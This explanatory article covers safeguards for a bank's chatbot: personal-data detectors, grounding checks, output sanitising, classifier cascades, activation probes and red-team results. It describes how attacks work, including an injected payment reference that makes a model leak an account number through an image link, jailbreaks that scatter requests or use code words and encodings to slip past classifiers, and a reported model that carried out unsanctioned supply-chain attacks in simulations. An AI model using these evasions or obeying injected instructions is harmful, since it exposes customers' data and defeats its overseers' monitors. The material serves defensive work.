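Detectors can miss even data with a fixed format, such as Social Security numbers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 documents from a large public collection of scanned pages. Presidio found 97% of the documents containing a Social Security number, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. Scans are harder to process than a chatbot's text, so all four might do better on answers. Still, the gap between them is large enough that the bank should test whichever one it buys.

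### False alarms in personal data

False alarms matter in masking because each one deletes text that should have stayed in the answer. On the tidy texts, about a quarter of the items Presidio flagged were false alarms, compared with 7.5% for Qwen.

Numbers cause many of the false alarms when a filter checks answers for personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) ran Presidio on tutoring conversations, where it flagged ordinary mathematics as identifiers, and only about 25% of what it flagged was personal data. Bank answers also contain a lot of numbers. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) tested OpenAI's Privacy Filter on 100 synthetic samples and found that dates made up 44.5% of its false alarms. None of the four detectors in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* could distinguish a home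 phone number from an employer's, so they might well mask the bank's own helpline. If a filter masked both the helpline and a date, "Call us on 555 0142 before 14 November" would become "Call us on [PHONE] before [DATE]".

A test that counts only missed personal data would reward a filter for deleting too much. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) measures both how much personal data the filter finds and how many business terms it leaves in place, and an operator could measure both on its own chatbot's answers.

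Once a detector finds an account number, the bank also has to decide whether the customer may see it. The bank's policy forbids disclosing one customer's data to another, but 4417 8820 belongs to the person who asked. A pattern matches any eight-digit account number, whoever owns it. The bank knows who has logged in, so ordinary code can compare the number with that customer's accounts and mask it only if it isn't one of them. This comparison is far more reliable than any of the detectors above. The bank would still need name recognition to find mentions of other people in an answer.

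Replacing real details with invented ones is better than masking them if the bank's aim is to keep data from the company that provides the model. *SurrogateShield* (2026) presents software that swaps in invented details of the same type before the text leaves the operator, then restores the real ones in the answer the customer sees. The model therefore receives a natural sentence. In the developers' own test on 1,124 queries, no real detail that they had labelled reached the provider, and no invented one remained in a displayed answer.

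### Grounding

An answer is grounded if each of its claims follows from the source documents. The bank's page gives no fee for stopping a payment, so the $15 is ungrounded. A grounding check would probably also have caught the false promise about the late fee, since nothing the software retrieved showed that anyone had waived it.

Systems compute grounding scores in several ways. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes one based on matching values. The software extracts the values stated in the answer, looks for each one in the source, allows for small differences in spelling, and checks any arithmetic. It combines the results into a weighted score, and the system withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold.

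The bank's draft states three values: the account number, the day of the month and the fee. The customer's payment record contains the first two, but no retrieved text contains "$15". With equal weights the score is 2/3, and the bank could give amounts of money more weight. Value matching is quick and easy to audit, but it doesn't check what a value refers to. If the page mentioned a $15 charge for a paper statement, the invented fee would match it and pass.

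Another method judges meaning. The software splits the answer into claims and gives a model each claim together with the source. The model returns the probability *p* that the source supports the claim. Suppose the three sentences of the draft get 0.98, 0.07 and 0.90. The average is 0.65, which looks tolerable, so an operator who wants one invented fee to count should use the lowest score:

grounding score = min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ) = 0.07

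A low score for a single claim also tells the software which sentence to repair.

The third method produces one score for the whole answer. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, have a second language model process the source, the question and the answer without generating anything. As it does so, the model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, for every token. The software takes these lists from a middle layer of the model, averages them over the tokens of the answer to get a vector **h**, and computes

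score = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

where **w** and *b* are weights fitted to answers that people have already labelled. Earlier detectors of this type used the hidden states of the model that had produced the answer, which a bank renting its model through an API cannot obtain. Here the bank can run the second model itself and keep the detector when the provider changes the first.

### How often grounding checks are wrong

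Rathmayr and colleagues fitted their detector on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people marked every passage that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. On the test set, the detector reached an AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the second model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Averaging the detector's score with that of another detector trained to mark faulty passages raised the AUROC to 0.924. However, the answers in RAGTruth came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

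*HalluGuard* (2025) gives results for detectors that judge single claims, averaged over eleven test sets. It reports balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of supported claims and the share of unsupported claims that the detector classes correctly:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

MiniCheck-7B, a model made for the task, averaged 77.4%, about the same as the 77.6% averaged by Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model more than four times its size. MiniCheck's results ranged from 59% on questions for experts to 88% on another set.

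False alarms are more likely for a whole answer than for a single claim. If a detector classes 77.4% of supported claims correctly and its errors are independent, an answer with three supported claims gets through without a false alarm only 0.774³ = 46% of the time, so a bank that blocked every answer with a flagged claim would block more than half of these answers. The bank could instead accept lower scores for most claims and be strict about amounts of money.

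Software can also repair an answer instead of blocking it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three kinds of repair on 916 answers that a detector had flagged: deleting the unsupported claims, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them. All three reduced the number of unsupported claims, according to judge models from three families. Deletion reduced it most, and rewriting kept the most content. But the software also edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, because only about 40% of what it marked as unsupported was actually unsupported.

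The paper also points out that deleting more of the answer will always improve this kind of score, because an empty answer makes no unsupported claims. The experiment didn't include judgments from human readers, so it doesn't show whether customers prefer a short safe answer or a fuller one with somewhat more errors.

A grounding check compares the answer with the source, so if the bank's page is out of date, a false answer passes.

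### Links, markup and code

A chat window usually turns the model's text into a formatted page, with headings, links and sometimes pictures, so the browser processes part of that text as instructions. If the output contains a script and the page includes it unchanged, the script may run on the customer's device.

An image in a chatbot's answer can leak data without the user clicking anything. Suppose an attacker puts an instruction in a payment reference, telling the model to add an image whose web address ends with the customer's account number. If the model follows it, the browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, and the attacker's server records the address, including the account number. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, calls this general mistake "improper output handling", which means passing a model's output to another program without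 checking it. Kim and colleagues count previews of images and clickable elements among the features that give attackers more ways to attack than plain text does.

The usual defence is ordinary web security, applied to the model as if it were an unknown visitor:

1. The software escapes the text, which means it replaces characters that have a meaning in web code with harmless equivalents. A script then appears on the screen as text and doesn't run.
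2. It restores a short list of permitted formatting, such as bold type and bullet points.
3. It removes images from outside servers.
4. It extracts the domain from each link and removes the link unless the domain is on the bank's list.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. The software has to split the address into its parts and compare the whole domain. If it only searches the address for the bank's name, it will accept a site such as northbank.example.attacker.example, which belongs to whoever owns attacker.example.

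Answers that go to another program need a different check. If the bank's software expects a record with fixed fields, it can reject any answer without them. A database should never run a command just because a model produced it.

Escaping and checking domains against a list are far more dependable than the detectors for personal data and grounding, because escaping works the same way on every character and a domain is either on the list or not.

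Cloud services also check links against known threats, as a blocklist does. Model Armor scans the first 256 addresses in an answer and blocks the entire answer if any of them is malicious. The unknown site in the bank's draft might be too new for any such list, or the model might have made up the address, which an attacker could later register. The bank's own list of domains blocks the link in both cases. Google Cloud says Model Armor doesn't decode encoded text, so a link could carry an account number in a form that its personal-data filter doesn't recognise.

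### The answer after cleaning

If each check simply masks or deletes what it finds, the customer receives this:

> Your rent comes out of account [ACCOUNT] on the first of each month. You can do it yourself at [LINK REMOVED].

Nothing in this answer is dangerous, but it is useless because the customer asked which account the rent comes out of, and the filter masked the account. Deleting the sentence about the fee also removed what "it" referred to, so the second sentence now seems to be about paying the rent.

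Numbered tags can preserve some of the meaning. AWS uses tags such as [NAME-1], which distinguish two people in the same text. Without numbers, "we moved $200 from account 4417 8820 to account 4417 9316" would become a transfer from [ACCOUNT] to [ACCOUNT]. Numbered tags wouldn't help the customer with the rent, who needs to recognise the account.

A more careful filter would treat the account number, which is correct, differently from the fee and the link. Code confirms that the account belongs to the customer and shows its last four digits. The software sends the rest back to the model with a note that the source gives no fee and that the link isn't allowed, and then checks the new draft from the beginning:

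> Your rent comes out of your account ending in 8820 on the first of each month. You can stop the payment in the app, under Regular payments. I don't have any information about a fee for this.

This version answers both questions, but it takes a second generation and a second round of checks. It also makes a new claim, about where to find the setting in the app, which the grounding check has to compare with the bank's page.

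### Filtering while the words appear

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing words as the model generates them so that users can start reading at once. However, an output filter can only check text that has already been generated, and users can read that text too unless the software holds it back.

If the model generates *r* tokens a second and the software holds back the first *n* for checking, the first words appear *n*/*r* seconds later, plus the time for the check. At 50 tokens a second, holding back 100 tokens adds two seconds, and holding back a complete answer of 400 tokens adds eight. If the software checks the answer in batches of 100 tokens, the customer mostly notices only the first delay, because the model generates the next batch while the customer reads, and few people read 50 tokens a second.

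Smaller batches shorten the wait but can split an item. If one batch ends with "account 4417" and the next begins with "8820", a pattern for eight digits matches neither. To prevent this, the software can hold back the last few characters of each batch until the next one arrives, which takes a fraction of a second. A grounding check needs more text, since it can't verify "Stopping the payment costs" before the amount appears. Waiting for a sentence of 25 tokens takes half a second.

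The alternative is to show everything immediately and check it afterwards. This avoids the delay, but when the filter finds a fault, the application has to withdraw the text. By then, the customer may already have read the fee or clicked the link.

The large cloud services leave the choice to the operator:

- Amazon's service holds back one or more pieces of the answer by default and scans them before the user sees them. In the other mode, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the pieces appear at once while the scan runs in the background, and the service blocks only what comes after the fault. This mode doesn't support masking.
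- Microsoft's Azure service also holds text back by default. If the operator switches to the asynchronous filter, Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The application then has to remove what it has already displayed.
- Google introduced streaming for Model Armor as a preview on May 12, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. One mode collects all the pieces and checks them together, and the other checks each piece as it arrives. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* notes that the streaming methods don't support masking at all.

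In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The words appear one after another until a message marks roughly 1,000 characters as protected material and the stream ends. At about four characters per token, 1,000 characters are 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, such as the bank's. Microsoft charges for the tokens the model generates before the filter stops it.

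Collecting the whole answer has its own limits. Several of Google's filters accept no more than 10,000 tokens in this mode, according to Google Cloud's *Sanificare prompt e risposte*, although few customer service answers come close to that. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* documents a gateway, a program between the application and Amazon's filter, that withholds the complete answer until it has passed one scan, so the user sees nothing until the whole text appears at once. For users who can't wait, the operator can stream the text and use the scan only for record-keeping.

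The default modes are the obvious choice for the bank. The number has to be masked before the customer reads it, and a two-second wait is far less harmful than showing someone a stranger's account.

### Setting the strength of the filter

Operators can usually choose how strict a filter is, but what the setting controls varies between products. Slack gives administrators three levels, and moving up a level mainly adds topics to the blocklist. "Default" aims to block attacks on the prompt, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" also aims to block the profiling of employees, such as questions about a colleague's performance. "None" turns these filters off but keeps Slack's other protections, including link filtering.

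In Model Armor, the topics stay the same and the operator adjusts the threshold. At "High", the filter flags only text that almost certainly breaks the rule. "Medium and above" flags more, and "Low and above" flags anything with even a slight sign of a violation. Google Cloud describes the risk of false alarms at these settings as very low, moderate and high, but gives no rates, so operators have to measure them on their own traffic. Google Cloud advises against "Low and above" for general content. For a first deployment, it suggests "High" for hate speech and harassment and a medium setting for prompt injection.

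Operators can set the threshold separately for each category, so the bank can put its filter for rude language at "High", where false blocks should be rare.

Model Armor has separate settings for personal data. The simplest version of its filter can detect US Social Security numbers, card numbers and financial account numbers, among others, but the bank has to set up the advanced version to mask them.

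Google Cloud recommends starting in shadow mode, which it calls "Inspect only" and Amazon calls "detect". This lets the bank see how many good answers a stricter setting would spoil before any customer is affected, but the filter doesn't protect the bank while it runs in this mode.

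## Using cheap and expensive classifiers in stages

Larger classifiers catch more but cost more to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compared classifiers of five sizes trained on the same data. The larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false blocks. The first prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers made from the same model. Running a check like that on every message comes close to the cost of running a second chatbot. A small classifier is affordable, but it makes too many mistakes to block messages on its own.

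Those mistakes matter less if the small classifier doesn't make the final decision. It can pass most messages and send only the suspicious ones to the large classifier, which decides whether to block them. Engineers call this a cascade.

### What two stages cost and what they miss

If the first check costs *c*₁ per message, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of the traffic goes on to the second, then

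average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Suppose the bank's small classifier costs $0.0001 per message and its large one $0.001 (both figures are invented). Running the large one on a million messages a day costs $1,000. If the small one checks every message first and escalates 10% of them, the average cost per message is 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.001 = $0.0002, or $200 a day, and only the escalated messages wait for the second check. If the small and large classifiers cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per message, the cascade is cheaper than the large classifier alone as long as the escalation rate *e* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, which is 90% here.

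The drawback is that the second stage never checks a forbidden message that the first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates a share *r*₁ of the forbidden messages and the second catches a share *r*₂ of those, the cascade catches a share *r*₁ × *r*₂ of all forbidden messages. That share can't exceed *r*₁, however good the second stage is.

The bank could use its input filter from the first example, which caught 95% of forbidden messages and wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate ones, as the second stage. If the first stage escalates 98% of the day's 1,000 forbidden messages, 980 reach the second stage, which blocks 931 of them. The bank then misses 69 a day, 19 more than with the filter alone. It could lower the first stage's threshold so that this stage escalates 99.5% of forbidden messages. If this raised *e* to 30%, the bank would catch about 14 more forbidden messages a day and pay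 $400 a day instead of $200.

False blocks cannot rise, because the large classifier now checks fewer legitimate messages. How many remain depends on which messages it wrongly blocks. If its 9,990 false blocks were spread evenly over the legitimate messages and the small classifier sent it a tenth of them, 999 would remain. All 9,990 would remain if the small classifier also flagged every message that the large one wrongly blocks. The actual number is probably closer to 9,990, since classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same messages.

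The first stage can be a simple rule. To catch promises of money, the bank could escalate every draft that contains a dollar amount or a word such as "refund" or "fee". This takes almost no computation, and it would have sent the late-fee draft to a stronger check. But a draft that reads "Don't worry, you won't have to pay that" would go straight to the customer.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

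The 2025 system had no cascade. Two classifiers checked everything, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Sharma and colleagues trained them almost entirely on generated examples:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. It names forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry. The permitted half helps to limit false blocks.
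2. A language model without training to refuse generated questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Other software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generated new attacks.
4. The researchers trained the classifiers on the results, together with harmless questions from contractors. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop an answer halfway.

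When a new threat appears, the developer edits the list and generates new examples. A bank could use the same method to train a classifier on its own rules without first collecting thousands of real violations.

The paper's best-known results come from two different systems. About 183 active human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first, a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. None of them got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical for Anthropic to deploy.

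The second system used smaller classifiers and covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this rise was not statistically significant, as one would expect from a difference of 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

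Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers for a week in February 2025. The system withstood the attacks for five days. On the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

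The surrounding software can also fail. During the earlier programme, a programming error released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it look as if one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the question and the answer together

Later testing exposed two weaknesses in the separate classifiers. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it through a longer text in harmless-looking pieces. They could also get the model to disguise its answer with code words, which the output classifier passed because it had never received the question. The bank's answer "Yes, now is a good time" is also hard to judge without the question, but here attackers create the problem on purpose.

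*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt and then the answer, in batches as the model generates it, using the conversation as context. A code word is easier to recognise alongside the text that gives it meaning, and the scattered pieces of a harmful request often come back together once the model starts to answer.

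Disguises also have a drawback for the attacker, because they make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model now checked the answers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needed about a third as much computation in front of it, and passed on only about 10% of the traffic. With *c*₂ set to 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4. Most of this saving came from a newer model and faster software rather than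 staging, since they had already cut the second stage's computation by a factor of three.

### Probes

The first stage accounted for 77% of the computation, so the next step was to replace it with one that needed less. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers the model computes for each token) as input instead of the text. The grounding detector of Rathmayr and colleagues is a probe on a second model, whereas Anthropic's probe uses activations that the answering model computes anyway.

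At each token *t*, the probe computes a score *z*ₜ as a weighted sum of activations, as the grounding detector does, but it uses activations from all the model's layers instead of one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on the same technique, also says that probes need little computation because they reuse the model's activations.

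Training a probe to judge unfinished answers takes two adjustments. First, one odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Second, each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score. The researchers therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ), so that tokens with low scores add very little to the total error and confident false alarms in harmless exchanges add a lot.

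On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more legitimate scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already found a similar benefit with a different escalation rule, in which a language model judged only the cases the probe was least certain about. That combination beat both of its parts at various computing budgets. The paper also found that certain words set off its probes in harmless contexts.

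In Anthropic's final design, the probe checks every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to the Haiku classifier. The probe's score still counts in the verdict:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025. The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag. Since the probe uses almost no computation, the formula gives about 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

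Probes are harder to audit than fixed patterns because a probe's score is a sum over many thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. *GateWatch* (2026) therefore proposes more compact and interpretable probes, and tests whether 1,000 of them can run at once without slowing the model.

### How the versions compare

Cunningham and colleagues measured security by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They report these results:

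| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

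The saving in computation is the most convincing result. It is large, and it follows from the design.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic describes a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38 was a rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The paper's table gives a refusal rate of 0.073% for the researchers' own version of the 2025 design on live traffic. From that baseline, refusals fell by about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the figure in the paper includes all refused queries, and the paper doesn't report how many were harmless.

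The security figures are based on very few events. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, but the testers found one, in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is encouraging but could be partly luck, and the researchers had also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions along the way. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either staged system. Outside experts found some for the version with two text classifiers, after substantial effort and with automated tools, but the table omits them.

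### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also checks conversations in stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who draw on OpenAI's 2025 documentation for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a monitor that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak.

A topic filter for biology escalates every message on the subject, including students' homework, so *e* depends on how popular the subject is. The advantage is that an attacker has to hide the subject of the conversation as well as its purpose. For a bank, "money" would be a useless first-stage topic because nearly every message is about it, but "investments" might work well.

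Both companies supplement their live filters with slower measures. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks that the live ones missed, and OpenAI bans accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors. Anthropic also exempts some users from the live classifiers.

### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested these safeguards. Both companies gave the testers far more help than an attacker would have, including prototypes, versions of the models without safeguards, and internal documents.

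According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers found that certain false statements in the input could get past early classifiers, and Anthropic fixed this. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded the conversation in a form the classifiers failed to recognise. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw. Anthropic doesn't name the new structure, but the exchange classifier fits the description.

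OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen vulnerability reports from AISI on its safeguards against biological misuse. Some concerned product configurations that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the model that got past OpenAI's AI-based protections. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

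OpenAI also reports that AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing one. AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans for them.

Most of these details come from the companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed the work and referred readers to the companies for the findings. AISI has since reported that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. According to Computer Weekly, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that testers could bypass every system they tried, but that finding a universal jailbreak now took several hours instead of minutes. UKTN's *AI safeguards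 improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) gives a roughly 40-fold increase in that time.

Outsiders have confirmed that the safeguards slow expert attackers but don't stop them. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its new design, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring, AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked its figures for cost and refusals.

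Some of AISI's more recent tests don't measure filters. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers switched off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, also without the public version's guardrails. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the tested version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. That may well be right, but the test provides no evidence about those safeguards.

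Companies give outside testers access voluntarily, and that access may be shrinking. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. OpenAI did give AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

### Operators without access to activations

Anthropic can attach a probe to Claude because it runs Claude, but the bank can't do this with a model it rents. The bank could fit a probe to a second model, as Rathmayr and colleagues did for grounding, but it would then have to process every message with that model too, so *c*₁ would no longer be close to zero. If the bank ran its chatbot on an open model, it could use a probe with almost no extra computation, but it would have to fit a new one whenever it replaced the model. For a bank that rents its model, the more practical cascade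 is a text check that needs little computation, followed by a language model given the written policy.

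## Recording conversations and finding problems across them

The filters described so far check one message or answer at a time while the customer waits, so they can miss problems that only show up across many conversations. One odd question about payment references means little, but forty in an hour from newly opened accounts probably mean that somebody is testing an attack. To notice this, the bank needs records it can count, compare and search.

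### The trace of one message

The trace of a request consists of spans, one for each step, and each span holds a start time, a duration and whatever details the engineers chose to record. For the message about the late fee, the trace might look like this (all values are invented):

| Step | Start | Duration | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 0 ms | 1,770 ms | Conversation 7731, message 3; decision: pass |
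| Input filter | 0 ms | 60 ms | Policy version 14; abuse 0.02, other people's accounts 0.11; threshold 0.80; pass |
| Search | 60 ms | 120 ms | Fee schedule, hardship page |
| Model call | 180 ms | 1,500 ms | Model version of September 12; 2,140 tokens in, 58 out; ended normally |
| Output filter | 1,680 ms | 90 ms | Policy version 14; investment advice 0.03, personal data 0.04, insults 0.01; threshold 0.80; pass |

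This exchange would not set off an alarm, because every step finished quickly and the draft with the false promise got low risk scores. Policy version 14 had no rule about money. Once the customer complains, a reviewer can use the trace to see which pages the search had found, and engineers can use it to list every other answer that went out under version 14. They also need the text of those answers to find out which ones also promised a refund.

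### OpenTelemetry's conventions

If one provider's software reports "prompt tokens" and another's "input tokens", a monitoring tool can't add them up until someone matches the two names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source telemetry project, publishes standard names to avoid this. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a call to a model, such as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. Only the type of operation and the provider are always mandatory. The conventions recommend also recording token counts, the reason the model stopped generating, and the exact model that answered. The model requested has a separate field, so the operator can notice if the provider has switched versions.

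The conversation's identifier is mandatory only when the recording software has it. A bank that manages the chat history itself may have to add the identifier. Without it, the bank can't join separate traces into a conversation. The list has no field for a policy version, so the bank would need its own. For filter scores, it could use OpenTelemetry's evaluation fields, which hold a name, a number and a label such as "pass" or "fail".

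Recording all this takes little work. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows a Python library that needs one line of code to start recording calls to OpenAI's models. The names in OpenTelemetry's conventions may still change, though, because the conventions have the status "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to their new location. OpenTelemetry asks that existing tools keep using the old names until the operator opts in to the new ones, so that an update doesn't empty anyone's charts without warning.

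### Why logs often leave out the text

OpenTelemetry makes the fields for the user's messages, the system prompt and the model's answer optional, and warns that the messages probably contain personal data. An older edition of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any tool that captures prompts and answers to let the operator turn this off. Another early OpenTelemetry text adds two practical reasons for leaving message text out by default: some models accept very large inputs, and sending that much data to the monitoring system can slow the application.

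Log size is a minor issue for the bank. At 2,200 tokens per exchange and about four characters per token, a million exchanges a day take up roughly 9 gigabytes. Protecting privacy is harder. The customer with the late fee mentioned a hospital stay, and logging the conversation copies that sentence into a system that engineers search every day and that another company may host.

The bank could mask the logs, but a tool such as Presidio would miss most of the health information in them, as it does in answers. Masking can also remove evidence, such as a web address that an attacker planted.

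The bank could also keep the text of only a random 1% of messages. It would then have about ten of the day's 1,000 forbidden ones, and when a customer complained, the text of that conversation would almost certainly be gone. A better scheme keeps every flagged message and 1% of the rest, but the software must then wait for the filters before deciding what to keep. OpenTelemetry's conventions list fields, such as the model's name, that should be present when a span starts because sampling may depend on them, but the filters have not yet checked the answer at that point.

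Neither scheme would have preserved the late-fee answer, which no filter flagged. A bank that has to investigate complaints therefore needs to keep all the text for a while, and legal duties to keep records may require this anyway. It can put the text in a separate store with few authorised readers and a fixed deletion date, and leave only a reference in the trace. Pal and colleagues report a similar arrangement at Uber, where routine measurements contain identifiers and totals but no raw messages. Uber keeps a sample of the text for debugging, which it redacts or cuts down, restricts to certain staff and deletes after a set period.

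### The block rate is not an error rate

The share of messages that the filter flagged is the easiest number to compute from the records, but it is also easy to misread. AWS lists it among the basic measurements for any guardrail, along with delay and errors.

Suppose the bank has improved its input filter. Of the million daily messages, 1,000 are still forbidden and the filter still catches 95% of them, but it now wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest:

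- correct flags: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- false flags: 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995
- all flags: 5,945, of which 950 / 5,945 = 16% are correct

The block rate is 0.59%, but a filter that flagged 5,945 messages, all of them legitimate, would have the same rate. If the number of flags rises by a thousand, the cause may be a thousand new attacks or a new savings product whose name resembles something on the blocklist. The chart looks the same in both cases, but the bank should tighten its defences in the first and loosen the filter in the second.

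Pal and colleagues likewise treat their own system's block rates, and disagreements between a filter in shadow mode and the active one, as hints about where to look for problems. Measuring an error rate requires messages whose correct label somebody has established independently.

Reviewers can do this quickly for flagged messages. If they read 500 of the 5,945, chosen at random, they will find about 80 correct flags, and their estimate of 16% will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate. At thirty seconds per message, the review takes a little over four hours.

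### Looking for misses

The 50 misses are somewhere among 994,055 unflagged messages. Even if reviewers read 3,000 of these at random and find nothing forbidden, they can't conclude that the filter misses nothing.

If a share *p* of the unflagged messages is forbidden, the chance that *n* random ones are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

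(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean messages, *p* could be as high as 0.1%, which is about 1,000 misses a day. The true number is 50, but the sample is too small to distinguish the two with any confidence. If there were 1,000 misses, the filter would be catching only 49% of forbidden messages instead of 95%, and twenty-five hours of reading would not be enough to tell which figure is right.

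Reading a larger sample lowers the limit slowly. To bring it down to 100 misses a day, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 messages, which would take 250 hours, and find no misses. But if there were really 50 misses a day, they would probably find one or two.

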